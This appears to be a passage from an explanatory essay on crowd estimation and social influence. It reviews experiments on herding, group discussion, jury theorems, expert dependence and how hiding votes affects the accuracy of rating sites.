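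In the Zurich experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, students sat in separate cubicles, in twelve groups of twelve, and answered each of six questions five times in a row. On two questions they learned nothing about anyone else's answers, on two they saw the group's arithmetic mean after each round, and on two they saw every member's answers. Answers within 40 per cent of the truth earned money, and those within 10 per cent earned the most. Students earned nothing extra for agreeing with the group or beating it, so their best reason for using other people's answers was to get closer to the truth.

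The researchers described three harmful effects. In the "social influence effect", answers became much more alike while the group's error hardly changed. In the "range reduction effect", the truth moved towards the edge of the group's range. In the "confidence effect", students' certainty, which they rated on a six-point scale after the first and fifth answers, rose more among those who had seen other people's answers.

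The group's error, however, fell slightly when students could see other answers, especially when they saw the mean, though only some of the statistical tests confirmed this. The researchers attributed the fall to the questions they had chosen, on which the geometric mean, their measure of the group's answer, was typically too low. Students who moved towards the higher arithmetic mean raised the geometric mean towards the right answer. The same feedback could increase the error on questions where people tend to guess too high.

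Some of the students' extra confidence was also justified. By the diversity prediction theorem, if diversity falls and the group's error does not rise, average individual error must fall. A letter by Farrell (2011) made this point by calculating what the students would have earned before and after seeing one another's answers. The typical student had good reason to trust her fifth answer more than her first, but an outsider had no such reason to trust the group more, even though the confidence and close agreement of its twelve members would probably have impressed him.

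Students' first answers varied more on questions where they knew nobody else would see their answers. The researchers suggest that people may have felt uneasy about showing the group an extreme answer. If so, voters who know that others will see their votes may adjust them, even on a site that hides other people's votes until they have voted.

### Ninety seconds of discussion

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, challenged the Zurich results. They asked students at the University of Pennsylvania 16 questions, such as the height of the tallest building in the world and the percentage of Americans with a pet. About 90 students answered every question twice on their own. The others, in groups of eight to ten, answered alone, saw a table of their group's answers, discussed the question in an online chat for 90 seconds and then answered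 alone again. Some groups earned money for each member's accuracy and others for the accuracy of the group's median, but the payment scheme made no consistent difference.

After the discussion, people's answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions under both payment schemes. Students who answered twice without discussion improved on none. The researchers concluded that aggregate estimates are more accurate when people interact than when they work alone.

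The figure of 12 questions out of 16 comes from comparing each person's error before and after the chat, so it does not support that conclusion. To contradict the Zurich result, the researchers needed to compare the error of each group's median before and after, and none of their main tests does so. When they reanalysed the Zurich data with their own method, they found that the Zurich students had improved individually too. The two experiments therefore agree that individual answers become more accurate and more alike when people see other people's answers.

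Individuals can easily become more accurate by learning what others think, even when the group becomes less accurate. In the earlier example, four people guessed 70, 90, 110 and 150 when the truth was 100. Their mean is off by 5, and their average squared error is 900. If they talk and all settle on 125, the group's answer is off by 25, but the average squared error falls to 625. Pilgrim and Becker found that individuals improve under nearly all conditions, including many in which the group gets worse. They add that even an expert should give the group's opinion some weight, though perhaps very little.

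Unlike the Zurich team, Gürçay and colleagues found no consistent rise in confidence, but they measured something different, asking each student how many group members would do worse than she would. A student can become much surer that her answer is roughly right without expecting to do better than more of the group, especially if everyone's answer has moved closer to hers. Their result therefore does not show that the confidence effect was a fluke.

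Their most useful finding for website design is that the member with the best first answer moved less than the others on 12 of the 16 questions, and the member with the worst moved more on all 16. Discussion therefore gave extra weight to better answers without anyone having to identify the experts. Even so, the median of the group's second answers was less accurate than its best member's first answer on every question. That is a harsh standard, because one of ten people will often be close by luck and nobody can tell beforehand which one.

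### The record of Delphi

In the Delphi procedure, experts answer privately, see a summary of the answers and then revise their own. Delphi also relies on experts revising selectively. Its anonymity should make them more willing to follow a good answer from a junior member and to ignore a bad one from a senior member.

Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright, which found that Delphi groups usually did better than both people working separately and ordinary discussion groups. They also cite a 1974 study in which a Delphi group that received reasons as well as statistics was more accurate than one that received only statistics.

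Comparing Delphi's last round with its first can make the method look better than it is, because people may improve just by thinking again. In Dalkey's experiment, the control group that received no feedback did as well as the others. But thinking again does not always help, and it did not help the Pennsylvania students who worked alone. Delphi therefore has to be tested on each kind of question against people who answer twice without feedback.

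*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes the experimental evidence on Delphi-like methods as mixed. It tested a simplified version in which people answered multiple-choice questions and saw only a summary of the group's answers before revising their own, and found that they still influenced one another substantially. When the obvious answer to a question is wrong, a summary of first answers makes that answer look more credible.

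### When accurate people hold their ground

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) tested how a group's structure affects its answer. They recruited 1,360 people online to answer questions such as how many sweets were in a jar or how many calories were on a plate. Most of them joined networks of 40. Each person in a network answered, then twice saw the average answer of the people she was connected to and revised her own. In half of the networks everyone had the same number of connections, and in the other half one central member had far more than anyone else. The other 320 people revised their answers twice without seeing anybody else's.

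In the equal networks, the group's mean became more accurate. In the centralised networks, the mean moved towards the central member's answer, so it improved only when that answer pulled the others towards the truth.

A simple model of such a network predicts that the mean won't change in the equal groups, because people who all give their neighbours the same weight should converge on the mean they started with. The groups improved because accurate people revised less. Suppose the four people who guessed 70, 90, 110 and 150 all see their mean of 105. If the people with the two best answers, 90 and 110, don't move and the other two move halfway to the mean, the new answers are 87.5, 90, 110 and 127.5. Their mean is 103.75, which is closer to 100. If instead only the person who said 150 doesn't move and the other three move halfway, the mean rises to 110.6.

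Whether people benefit from seeing the mean therefore depends on whether the stubborn ones are more accurate. They tend to be slightly more accurate. Mahjabin and Baten report that, on four questions from a later experiment, the correlation between people's initial error and the weight they gave their own answer was between −0.12 and −0.19. On a topic where confident people are often wrong, the correlation could be positive.

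Becker and colleagues also calculated that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a gain of the size they found. But in a follow-up experiment with financial forecasts, the groups converged on the mean of their first answers, and individuals became more accurate while the groups did not.

The two kinds of network correspond to two ways of showing votes. When people all answer before seeing the same summary, each has had an equal say in it. On a page with a running score, the first few voters occupy something like the central position, because their votes influence everyone who votes later and no earlier votes influence the very first voter.

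Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026) also found that central influence does harm. In their laboratory groups, people repeatedly guessed at an unknown fact from a private hint and their neighbours' earlier guesses. Groups with central influencers did poorly even when the hints were accurate, and they did better when the central members had no hint. A central member with a hint may let it outweigh what the others know, while one without a hint can only pass on the others' information.

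Participants in that experiment also copied their better-informed neighbours too little. This may be because people underestimate how often others are right. In *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), people guessed that earlier participants had been right 57 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent when they had a larger incentive, and both guesses were too low. Showing people more of one another's answers therefore does not always lead to excessive copying.

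The reanalysis by Almaatouq and colleagues, described earlier, showed that centralised influence can still help if a few enormous guesses distort the mean. They suggest this is why studies disagree about whether people should talk or just exchange numbers. Influence becomes more centralised in an open discussion, where talkative or persuasive members gain more of it, but stays closer to equal in Delphi. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) also concludes that discussion sometimes helps and sometimes harms, depending on how the first answers are spread, while exchanging numbers has a steadier effect.

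### Many separate conversations

Discussion worked much better in a large experiment at a live event. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), a speaker asked an audience of 5,180 people eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave them 20 seconds to write down each answer. The audience then split into groups of five, which discussed four of the questions and had a minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

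The average of four groups' agreed answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 people's first answers. A thousand extra people had done little to reduce the larger crowd's error, because its members shared a bias that averaging could not remove. The groups' agreed answers were less biased than the average of their members' first answers, so discussion had removed some of that bias.

People's second answers to the questions they had discussed were also better, with an average error 31 per cent smaller. On the four questions that nobody discussed, averaging the second answers instead of the first reduced the error by less than 3 per cent, so thinking again explains little of the gain.

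Answers within each group ended up closer together, as in Zurich, but the groups moved further apart. Averaging the answers of people who each came from a different group gave an error 26 per cent lower than averaging the same number of people from complete groups. The average of five people's second answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers.

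To see what the groups had done in that minute, the researchers simulated seven simple rules, including taking the median, following the most confident member and giving less weight to outlying answers. The real groups were more accurate than any of the rules. In a laboratory repeat with 100 people, participants mostly said they had shared arguments and reasoned together, rating this description 7.7 out of 10 on average. The description "we averaged our estimates" scored 5 or less on every question.

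The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain. The main comparison covers only four questions and uses only the 280 groups whose members all gave valid answers, about a quarter of the groups that 5,180 people could form. People who filled in every sheet properly may also have discussed the questions more carefully. The groups were compared with an average of the first answers, and the median of a large crowd might have been closer to the truth.

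Later experiments support the basic finding. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) cites three replications and another 2026 study in which people answered alone and then tried to agree in an online chat. Averages of the groups' answers again beat those of large independent crowds, so the benefit does not seem to require meeting face to face. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews research on human groups and notes that even small groups can show the wisdom of crowds, and that short discussions can make them more accurate. It also warns that discussion can spread misinformation from a few members to the rest.

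Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues then repeated the procedure with AI language models, which let them separate the effect of discussion from that of seeing estimates. Three models from different companies estimated the number of disks in a jar. Seeing one another's estimates made the models more accurate, but discussing the estimates in short messages helped more. Groups of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion, as in the earlier test with AI forecasters. However, models may respond to one another differently than people do.

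### Answering in turn

On most rating sites, people answer at different times and don't talk to each other. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) tested a setup closer to this in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*. They collected about 510,000 answers from 1,707 people online to 1,000 questions on 50 subjects, ranging from the age of buildings to the meaning of facial expressions. Each person saw one of four displays: no earlier answers, the three most recent answers, three answers from the most confident people, or the crowd's consensus so far. The consensus was the running median for numerical questions and a list of the three most popular answers for multiple-choice questions. In every version, the first three people to answer a question saw no one else's answers.

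The researchers scored each crowd by the percentage it beat of individuals who had not seen other people's answers. They also reported how far the crowd's numerical answers were from the truth and how many multiple-choice questions it got right.

| What people saw first | Individuals beaten, numerical questions | Average error, numerical questions | Individuals beaten, multiple choice | Correct answers, multiple choice |
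|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Three most recent answers | 69% | 17% | 60% | 72% |
| Three most confident answers | 67% | 16% | 59% | 71% |
| Consensus so far | 63% | 19% | 57% | 67% |

Seeing the consensus clearly hurt the crowd on multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy fell from 72 to 67 per cent, or about 30 more wrong answers out of 600. On numerical questions, the crowd that saw the consensus beat fewer individuals than the blind crowd did, but its average error was smaller. The consensus may have done slight harm on most questions but prevented a few very large errors, which count heavily in an average. Seeing recent answers or confident answers made no significant difference to the crowd's ranking.

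Early mistakes explain much of the harm. When the first three answers to a question happened to be poor, the crowds that saw recent or confident answers recovered, but the crowd that saw the consensus did not, even though the page showed how many answers the consensus was based on. A list of the last three answers drops an early mistake as soon as three more people have answered, but the mistake can affect a running median indefinitely. This suggests that hiding the first three votes is not enough to protect a running score, at least if people rely on it as heavily as these participants did.

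Simoiu and colleagues also cite a study by Asher Koriat that found group discussion improved answers when individuals did better than chance and worsened them when individuals did worse. Discussion seems to strengthen whatever view most people start with. But voting in turn, with earlier votes visible, sometimes helped Frey and van de Rijt's groups on questions that most people got wrong.

Not every test of voting in turn has found harm. In *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016) measured the quality of up-voted content by testing people who had read it, rather than by asking voters whether they liked it. They set up short online courses in programming and art. Ten people in each course answered practice questions and explained their answers. Other people, in groups of 25, then up-voted the best explanations. Three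 groups could see earlier votes, with the most popular explanations at the top, and one group saw the explanations in random order without votes. New students then read only the two winning explanations for each topic and took a test.

Students who read the explanations chosen with visible votes reported learning significantly more than those who read the ones chosen with hidden votes. They also scored higher on the test, but that difference could be due to chance. Professors who graded the explanations found no clear difference between the two sets, though they gave slightly higher marks to the one chosen with hidden votes.

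This is weak evidence in favour of visible votes. Each course had only one group that voted blind, so an unlucky choice by those 25 people would make blind voting look worse, no matter how many students later read the result. Reported learning is also an imperfect measure, because students estimated at the end of the course how much they had known at the start. And because the groups with visible votes also saw a sorted list, the effect of the votes cannot be separated from the effect of the order. Still, the result undermines the usual assumption that a blind vote must identify the better content.

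### Forecasting in teams

Forecasters gain more from working together when there is relevant information to find. The Good Judgment Project, which Barbara Mellers helped to lead, competed in a tournament, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, to forecast world events. Gürçay and colleagues report that its teams were more accurate than people who forecast alone. Team members shared information and reasons, encouraged one another and corrected obvious mistakes in one another's forecasts.

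People can find out little about a trivia question in 90 seconds, but they can learn more about an election three months away by following the news, and team members can divide the reading. Some of the gain may have come from motivation, since people probably try harder when teammates will notice. A site that only reveals a number after each vote offers neither benefit, so the success of these teams supports sharing reasons more than showing a running score.

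### Answer, look, answer again

In most of the experiments that report gains, people answer alone, then see or discuss other answers, and then answer again. A site follows the same procedure when it hides votes until a user has voted and then lets the user revise. Estimize's pilot also used this procedure, but the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for most companies.

| Study | What people saw between answers | Individual answers | Aggregate |
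|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | The group's mean or all twelve answers, four times | Better | Little change |
| Gürçay and colleagues | The group's answers and a 90-second chat | Better on 12 of 16 questions | Main tests do not cover it |
| Becker, Brackbill and Centola, equal networks | The average of their neighbours' answers, twice | Better | Better |
| Navajas and colleagues | A minute of discussion in groups of five | Better | Much better |
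| Estimize pilot | The consensus and everyone's forecasts | Better for 10 of 13 companies | Worse for 10 of 13 companies |

The conflict between Estimize and the other studies is smaller than it looks, because the blind and revised averages were about equally accurate over all 13 companies. Becker and colleagues' model predicts this when everyone moves a similar distance towards the mean, and the follow-up with financial forecasts had a similar result.

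The gain is also probably smaller on Estimize than in a trivia experiment. Students who guess Switzerland's population density are often wrong by a factor of ten, so almost any information about other people's guesses will bring the worst ones closer to the truth. Estimize's users could already see eight quarters of past earnings and the Wall Street consensus, so most of them started near a sensible figure. Much of the remaining error came from surprises that no other user could have told them about.

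Users also saw one another's figures but could not ask why someone expected a higher one. If a forecaster has learned that a factory has closed, the others see her low forecast but not the reason for it. They may average it with their own when they should adopt it.

The crowds were also structured differently. Estimize's users all looked at the same list, where some users' forecasts had more influence than others, and the consensus included people who had already seen earlier forecasts. In the study by Navajas and colleagues, each group talked separately, so a group that followed a confident but mistaken member could not mislead the other groups.

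The formulas for shared and personal error show how much this separation matters. In the earlier example, 100 people have a common bias of 5 and a typical personal error of 10, and their blind average is typically off by 5.1. If they instead talk in 20 groups of five, and discussion halves the bias but leads each group to adopt the answer of one random member, the average of the 20 answers is typically off by about 3.4. If discussion doesn't reduce the bias, that average is typically off by 5.5, only slightly worse than voting blind. If all 100 people talk together, halve the bias and then follow one random person, their answer is typically off by 10.3.

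A site could copy this arrangement without gathering people at the same time. After a user votes, it could show her the votes and reasons of four others, chosen at random from people who had voted blind, and invite her to revise. She would learn from them, and no early vote would be shown to everyone. None of these experiments tested such an arrangement on restaurant or film ratings.

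## What hiding votes cannot make independent

Separate small groups stop one group's mistake from spreading to the others, but they don't prevent mistakes that people in every group already share. Two forecasters who have never seen each other's votes can both be wrong about a company because they read the same newspaper. Under a hide-until-vote rule, their judgements are still independent in the sense that neither influences the other. But the formulas for crowd accuracy depend on whether people's errors are correlated, whatever the reason.

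### Independence given the truth

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish causal dependence, where one person's opinion affects another's, from probabilistic dependence, where one opinion helps to predict another. Opinions that don't affect one another can still predict one another, and often should. If two jurors are competent, learning that one thinks the defendant is guilty makes guilt more likely, and so makes it more likely that the other juror thinks so too.

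Condorcet's theorem therefore requires votes to be independent given the truth, meaning that once we know the right answer, one person's vote doesn't help us predict anyone else's. If we know what the ox weighed, for example, learning that one visitor guessed 50 lb too high should not change what we expect the next visitor to guess.

Votes may not be independent, even when they are hidden, if something else influences all the voters. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine that sunny weather makes jurors see the good in a defendant. Even if we already know that the defendant is innocent and the jurors have never spoken, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the sun was shining, which makes it more likely that the next juror also voted to acquit.

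Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that if no opinion affects any other, opinions are independent once we hold fixed everything that influences more than one voter. A perfect hide-until-vote rule would achieve this kind of independence. For opinions to be independent given the truth, the truth would also have to be the only thing that influences more than one voter. Voters on real sites also share the wording of the question, the news and the price on the box.

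### A hundred readers of one article

Suppose 100 people read the same news article and then answer a yes-or-no question on a site that hides all votes. The article points to the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and each reader independently understands it correctly 80 per cent of the time. Each person is then right 74 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). If their errors were independent, the majority would almost never be wrong. But they all rely on the same article, so the majority is right only about 90 per cent of the time. A majority of seven people with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would be right slightly more often, 92 per cent of the time.

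When the article is mistaken, about 80 of the 100 people vote for the wrong answer. The result looks like a well-founded consensus, and nobody has copied anyone else's vote.

The votes are also not independent given the truth. If we know the right answer and learn that one reader got it wrong, the chance that the next reader is wrong rises from 26 to 38 per cent, because the article itself may be misleading. After ten wrong votes in a row, the article is almost certainly misleading, and the chance is 80 per cent. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) make the same point about an eleventh juror when the first ten are mistaken.

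In their model, a larger jury is more likely to reach the best interpretation of the evidence, but that interpretation may be false. For example, the wind might have blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of the crime. Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the evidence points the right way 90 per cent of the time, and each juror interprets it correctly 60 per cent of the time. If twelve jurors all vote to convict, the probability of guilt is 89 per cent. In Condorcet's model, where jurors are independently right 60 per cent of the time, it would be above 99 per cent. In the shared-evidence model, adding jurors cannot raise the probability above 90 per cent, so if a court requires 95 per cent certainty, a unanimous jury of any size could not justify a conviction.

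Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that adding voters may make a crowd less accurate, even when most questions are easy. Suppose each person has a 90 per cent chance of being right on six questions in ten, and a 40 per cent chance on the other four, where the evidence is slightly misleading. One person is right 70 per cent of the time. A very large crowd gets all the easy questions right and all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right 60 per cent of the time.

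Giving people different things to read would help more than hiding votes in such cases. If ten articles were each right nine times in ten, independently of one another, and ten people read each one, the majority of the 100 would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. But news articles often repeat one another, so a site would find it hard to supply ten independent ones.

### Following a leader without losing independence

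Voters can share an influence without their errors being correlated. *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund, 1994) gives an example with two voters and an opinion leader who does not vote. The leader is right 80 per cent of the time. Each voter is right 60 per cent of the time and agrees with the leader 60 per cent of the time.

| | Both voters right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
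|---|---|---|---|
| Leader right | 26% | 48% | 6% |
| Leader wrong | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Both voters are right 36 per cent of the time, exactly 0.6 × 0.6, so when one is right, the other is no more likely to be right. Estlund adds that deference can improve a crowd. In his comparison case, the voters were right only 55 per cent of the time before they began to follow the leader more closely.

The example does not extend easily to a website with hundreds of voters. Whenever the leader is wrong, the two voters are either both right or both wrong. They offset this by disagreeing more often than chance would predict when the leader is right, which a large crowd has little room to do. If the voters have nothing in common except the leader, a correlation of about 0.01 remains between their errors. Even this small correlation lowers the crowd's accuracy, because each voter has only an even chance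 of being right when the leader is wrong. A large crowd of these voters is therefore right about 90 per cent of the time, whereas 101 voters with the same individual accuracy and independent errors would be right 98 per cent of the time.

Estlund himself shows that people who defer must still use some judgement of their own. A reader might vote with the *New York Times* editorials 70 per cent of the time but choose when to disagree no better than at random. If the editorials are right 70 per cent of the time, this reader is right only 58 per cent of the time, and such readers' errors will be correlated. To follow the paper that closely and remain independent, readers would have to be right at least 70 per cent of the time, by recognising the subjects on which it tends to go wrong.

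A reliable leader may be more of a problem than an unreliable one. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) shows that the jury theorem can fail when a leader's opinions are reliable, and concludes, paradoxically, that good leaders may be bad for a democracy that relies on the theorem. Film sites face a similar problem with a respected critic, because they can hide other users' votes but not the critic's review.

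### Whether a follower's vote adds weight

Philosophers have asked the related question of whether a layman should side with eight experts against two. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, says that he should not do so automatically. A guru's devoted followers all believe what the guru believes, so counting them adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. Similarly, a rumour becomes no more credible when another person repeats it uncritically.

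Goldman's argument uses the odds that a claim is true. Suppose the odds are even, and Ann, who is right 70 per cent of the time, says the claim is true. The odds become 7 to 3, a probability of 70 per cent. Bob's agreement then raises the odds only if he is more likely to agree with Ann when she is right than when she is wrong.

| How Bob reaches his view | Chance that he agrees with Ann when she is right | Chance that he agrees when she is wrong | Probability of the claim after both endorse it |
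|---|---|---|---|
| Copies her whether or not she is right | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Listens to her and checks a little | 80% | 50% | 79% |
| Judges separately, with the same accuracy | 70% | 30% | 84% |

Bob's vote can be worthless even if he doesn't always copy Ann. In the first row he agrees with her only 80 per cent of the time, but he is as likely to agree when she is wrong as when she is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". He accepts that a follower adds weight to a view if they examine the reasons for it and might have rejected it. A smaller group of experts can therefore outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on one another.

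Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that dependent opinions sometimes count. He argues that Goldman's formal proof that they never do relies on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples of the guru and the rumour are unconvincing.

Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013, in an argument that Barnett describes and answers in *Belief Dependence*. Suppose you are cheating in a logic exam. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have another, but you saw Chad copy Beth. According to Lackey, Chad's answer is still some evidence if he checked Beth's work, or even if he only checked that she was good at logic. She argues that if he copied without thinking, he was irrational, and you can discount his answer for that reason, without any special rule about dependence.

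Barnett replies with a case in which nobody is irrational. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by how it moves its head, and millions of other people judge by how it struts. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and everybody applies them correctly. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the two answers are still about equally likely. The millions' numbers add nothing, even if they don't copy one another, because they all use the same method. Barnett proposes that a further opinion adds nothing if we could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions we already had.

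Goldman's test already gives some weight to anyone who might have noticed a mistake, so Lackey's careful follower is not really a counterexample to it. Goldman and Lackey's disagreement matters more for people who check only whether the source is trustworthy. Chad's good opinion of Beth is useful to someone who knows nothing about her, but a tenth person's good opinion adds little if all ten rely on the same reputation.

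### What 500 votes are worth

Suppose a product has 500 ratings, of which 100 are blind and 400 come from people who saw the average of those 100. If the 400 copied the average, Goldman's argument applies, and the score is only as accurate as 100 independent ratings. If they moved 80 per cent of the way towards it, the score is as accurate as about 140 independent ratings, and if they moved halfway, 250. If they moved only part of the way, their votes still add information, but the plain average gives the first 100 people too much weight.

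Even a herded vote may carry information that the average rating does not show. A buyer whose kettle caught fire would not have gone along with a 4.6-star average, so 400 buyers who did are evidence that few kettles caught fire.

A hide-until-vote rule helps less when voters already share errors before they reach the page. If the correlation between their errors is 0.1, 500 blind ratings are only as informative as 9.8 independent ones, and the first 100 alone are as informative as 9.2. Hiding the score from the other 400 people would then gain almost nothing, even if all of them would otherwise have copied it.

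### Scores that shape the experience

Many voters see the score long before they vote. A diner who chose a restaurant for its 4.6 stars expects an excellent meal, and may find a good one disappointing. Another who walked in without seeing the rating may be delighted with the same food. The high score could instead persuade the first diner that the meal must be good. Either way, the earlier ratings affect the later one, even though the rating page hides them.

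Expectations also affect who votes. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reviews research which found that people are more likely to post a review when their experience differs from what they expected, so a high score may make disappointed customers especially likely to post.

A shop could measure these effects by hiding the score from a random group of shoppers before they buy, then comparing their ratings with everyone else's. Few shops would want to, because the score helps them sell. Using ratings from people who received the product as a gift would be cheaper but less reliable, since they also differ from buyers in other ways.

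### Buyers who choose and raters who volunteer

A product's score also affects how many more ratings it gets. Suppose 1,000 products are equally good, and customers' blind ratings of each would average three stars. Half of the products happen to receive one star from their first customer, and half receive five. Shoppers avoid the one-star products, which get no more ratings. Each five-star product attracts another 99 customers, whose ratings bring its average down to 3.02. The average displayed score across all the products is then about two stars, even though every rating was honest and blind, because the unlucky products never get the ratings that would raise their scores.

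The people who post ratings may not be typical buyers either. Suppose that of 1,000 buyers, 700 would give four stars, 200 would give five and 100 would give one, for an average of 3.9. If 2 per cent of the four-star group, 10 per cent of the five-star group and 20 per cent of the one-star group post a rating, the site collects 54 ratings with an average of 3.3. Hiding the score does not lead the other 686 people in the four-star group to post.

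According to Chen and colleagues, earlier studies found that requests for reviews bring in customers with moderate experiences. In a study of four large retailers, ratings prompted by an email were up to half a star higher than unprompted ones.

Chen and colleagues examined the review box on Steam, which appears after about three hours of play. They compared reviews written just above and below that threshold, before and after Steam introduced the box, using 21.6 million reviews of 315 games. After the box was introduced, there were 4.25 times as many reviews just above the threshold as just below it, and the jump in the share of positive reviews at the threshold grew by 6.6 percentage points. As in Di Lizia's study, the comparison cannot separate the effect of hiding the score from that of inviting new people to review.

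The new reviews also changed less when opinion of a game changed. The researchers used reviews from the first two hours of play, which the box did not prompt, as an indicator of opinion. Before the box, 73 per cent of a month's movement in those early reviews also appeared in reviews written just above the three-hour point, compared with 18 per cent afterwards. Just below that point, the figure fell from 81 to 64 per cent. A rating label with fixed boundaries, applied to the reviews just above three hours, responded to 42 per cent of downturns before the box and 12 per cent after it.

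The reviews were still useful as a warning. There were so many more of them that together they distinguished real changes from noise almost as well as before, but a given change now moved the score less. A site that attracts new voters when it starts hiding votes may need to adjust its labels, and should not compare its new scores directly with its old ones.

### News, forecasts and AI models

When forecasters share public information, using it can make each forecast more accurate but their average less accurate. For example, the earlier forecaster could cut her typical error from 10 cents to about 4.5 by giving a weight of 0.8 to a consensus that typically misses by 5. If 100 such forecasters do this without seeing one another's forecasts, their average typically misses by 4 cents, because it contains four fifths of the consensus's error. If they had instead submitted their own estimates,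 with independent errors, the average would typically have missed by 1 cent.

Estimize's blind users could still see Wall Street's consensus. A site could hide that figure too, or ask forecasters for the estimate they had reached before looking it up, but it cannot make people forget a number they have already read.

People who consult AI models may also pick up the same errors, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* argues that switching between models would not prevent this. Three models from different companies, all since superseded, forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the variance formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. That probably exaggerates how far they share mistakes, because the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. If one forecaster always answered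 30 per cent and another always answered 60, their errors would have a correlation of 1 merely because they faced the same outcomes. The paper also found that, before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters had overestimated the chance of events on much the same subjects as the models did, so a forecaster who consults a model may find her own mistake confirmed. But the comparison covered only five subjects, and the study's test on Metaculus, described earlier, found no such effect.

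### Hiding votes or correcting them afterwards

A site that has already shown its scores can try to remove the herding from its data. In the running-mean model, a vote combines the voter's own view with the score she saw, so the site can work backwards:

own view = (vote − w × score seen)/(1 − w)

The diner who saw 4.6 stars and gave four had a pull, w, of 0.625, and with that value the formula recovers her own view of three stars. If the site assumes a pull of 0.5, it gets 3.4, and if it assumes 0.7, it gets 2.6. With a pull of 0.625, the formula also assigns three stars to someone who saw 4.6, thought the meal was worth four and voted four. The corrected average can still be right if the site knows the average pull and the pull is unrelated to people's opinions. Stronger herding makes the method less reliable. At a pull of 0.8, rounding a vote by half a star changes the estimated view by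 2.5 stars, and at a pull of 1 the formula can't recover a person's view because the vote depends only on the rating they saw.

A site can hide votes without knowing how strongly people herd, because it only has to control what voters see. Hiding them cannot repair votes already cast, but a correction can if the site recorded the score each voter saw. Correcting other sources of error requires different information.

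| Source of error | Whether hiding votes removes it | What a correction needs |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the rating page | Yes, for new votes | The score each voter saw and the strength of its pull |
| Score read before buying | No | Ratings from people who had not seen the score |
| Untypical raters | Only if it changes who votes | The views of buyers who did not vote |
| Shared news, forecasts or AI models | No | What voters consulted and how far they relied on it |
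| Bias common to all voters | No | Similar past questions with known answers |

For some purposes a site needs neither remedy. According to Columbia Business School's summary of the model by Besbes and Scarsini, herding can shift a product's average rating far from its true value but usually preserves its rank among competitors. A shop that uses ratings only to rank kettles may therefore lose little. But the order can change if people with low opinions are also the most easily influenced, as in the earlier example of two restaurants.

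Using both methods would be better than choosing one. A site could hide the score from a random tenth of its voters and compare their ratings with the rest. For one product with 500 ratings, and individual ratings that typically differ by a star, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.15 stars, which is too large to detect modest herding. Across a thousand such products, the uncertainty in the average gap falls to about 0.005 stars, so the site could precisely measure the average effect of showing the score and use it to correct the other ratings.

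Even a comparison of blind ratings with ratings influenced by other people's votes cannot reveal an error that both groups make. If a kettle tends to leak after six months and nearly everyone rates it in the first week, neither set of ratings will reflect the fault. The shop would have to look for it in its records of returns.
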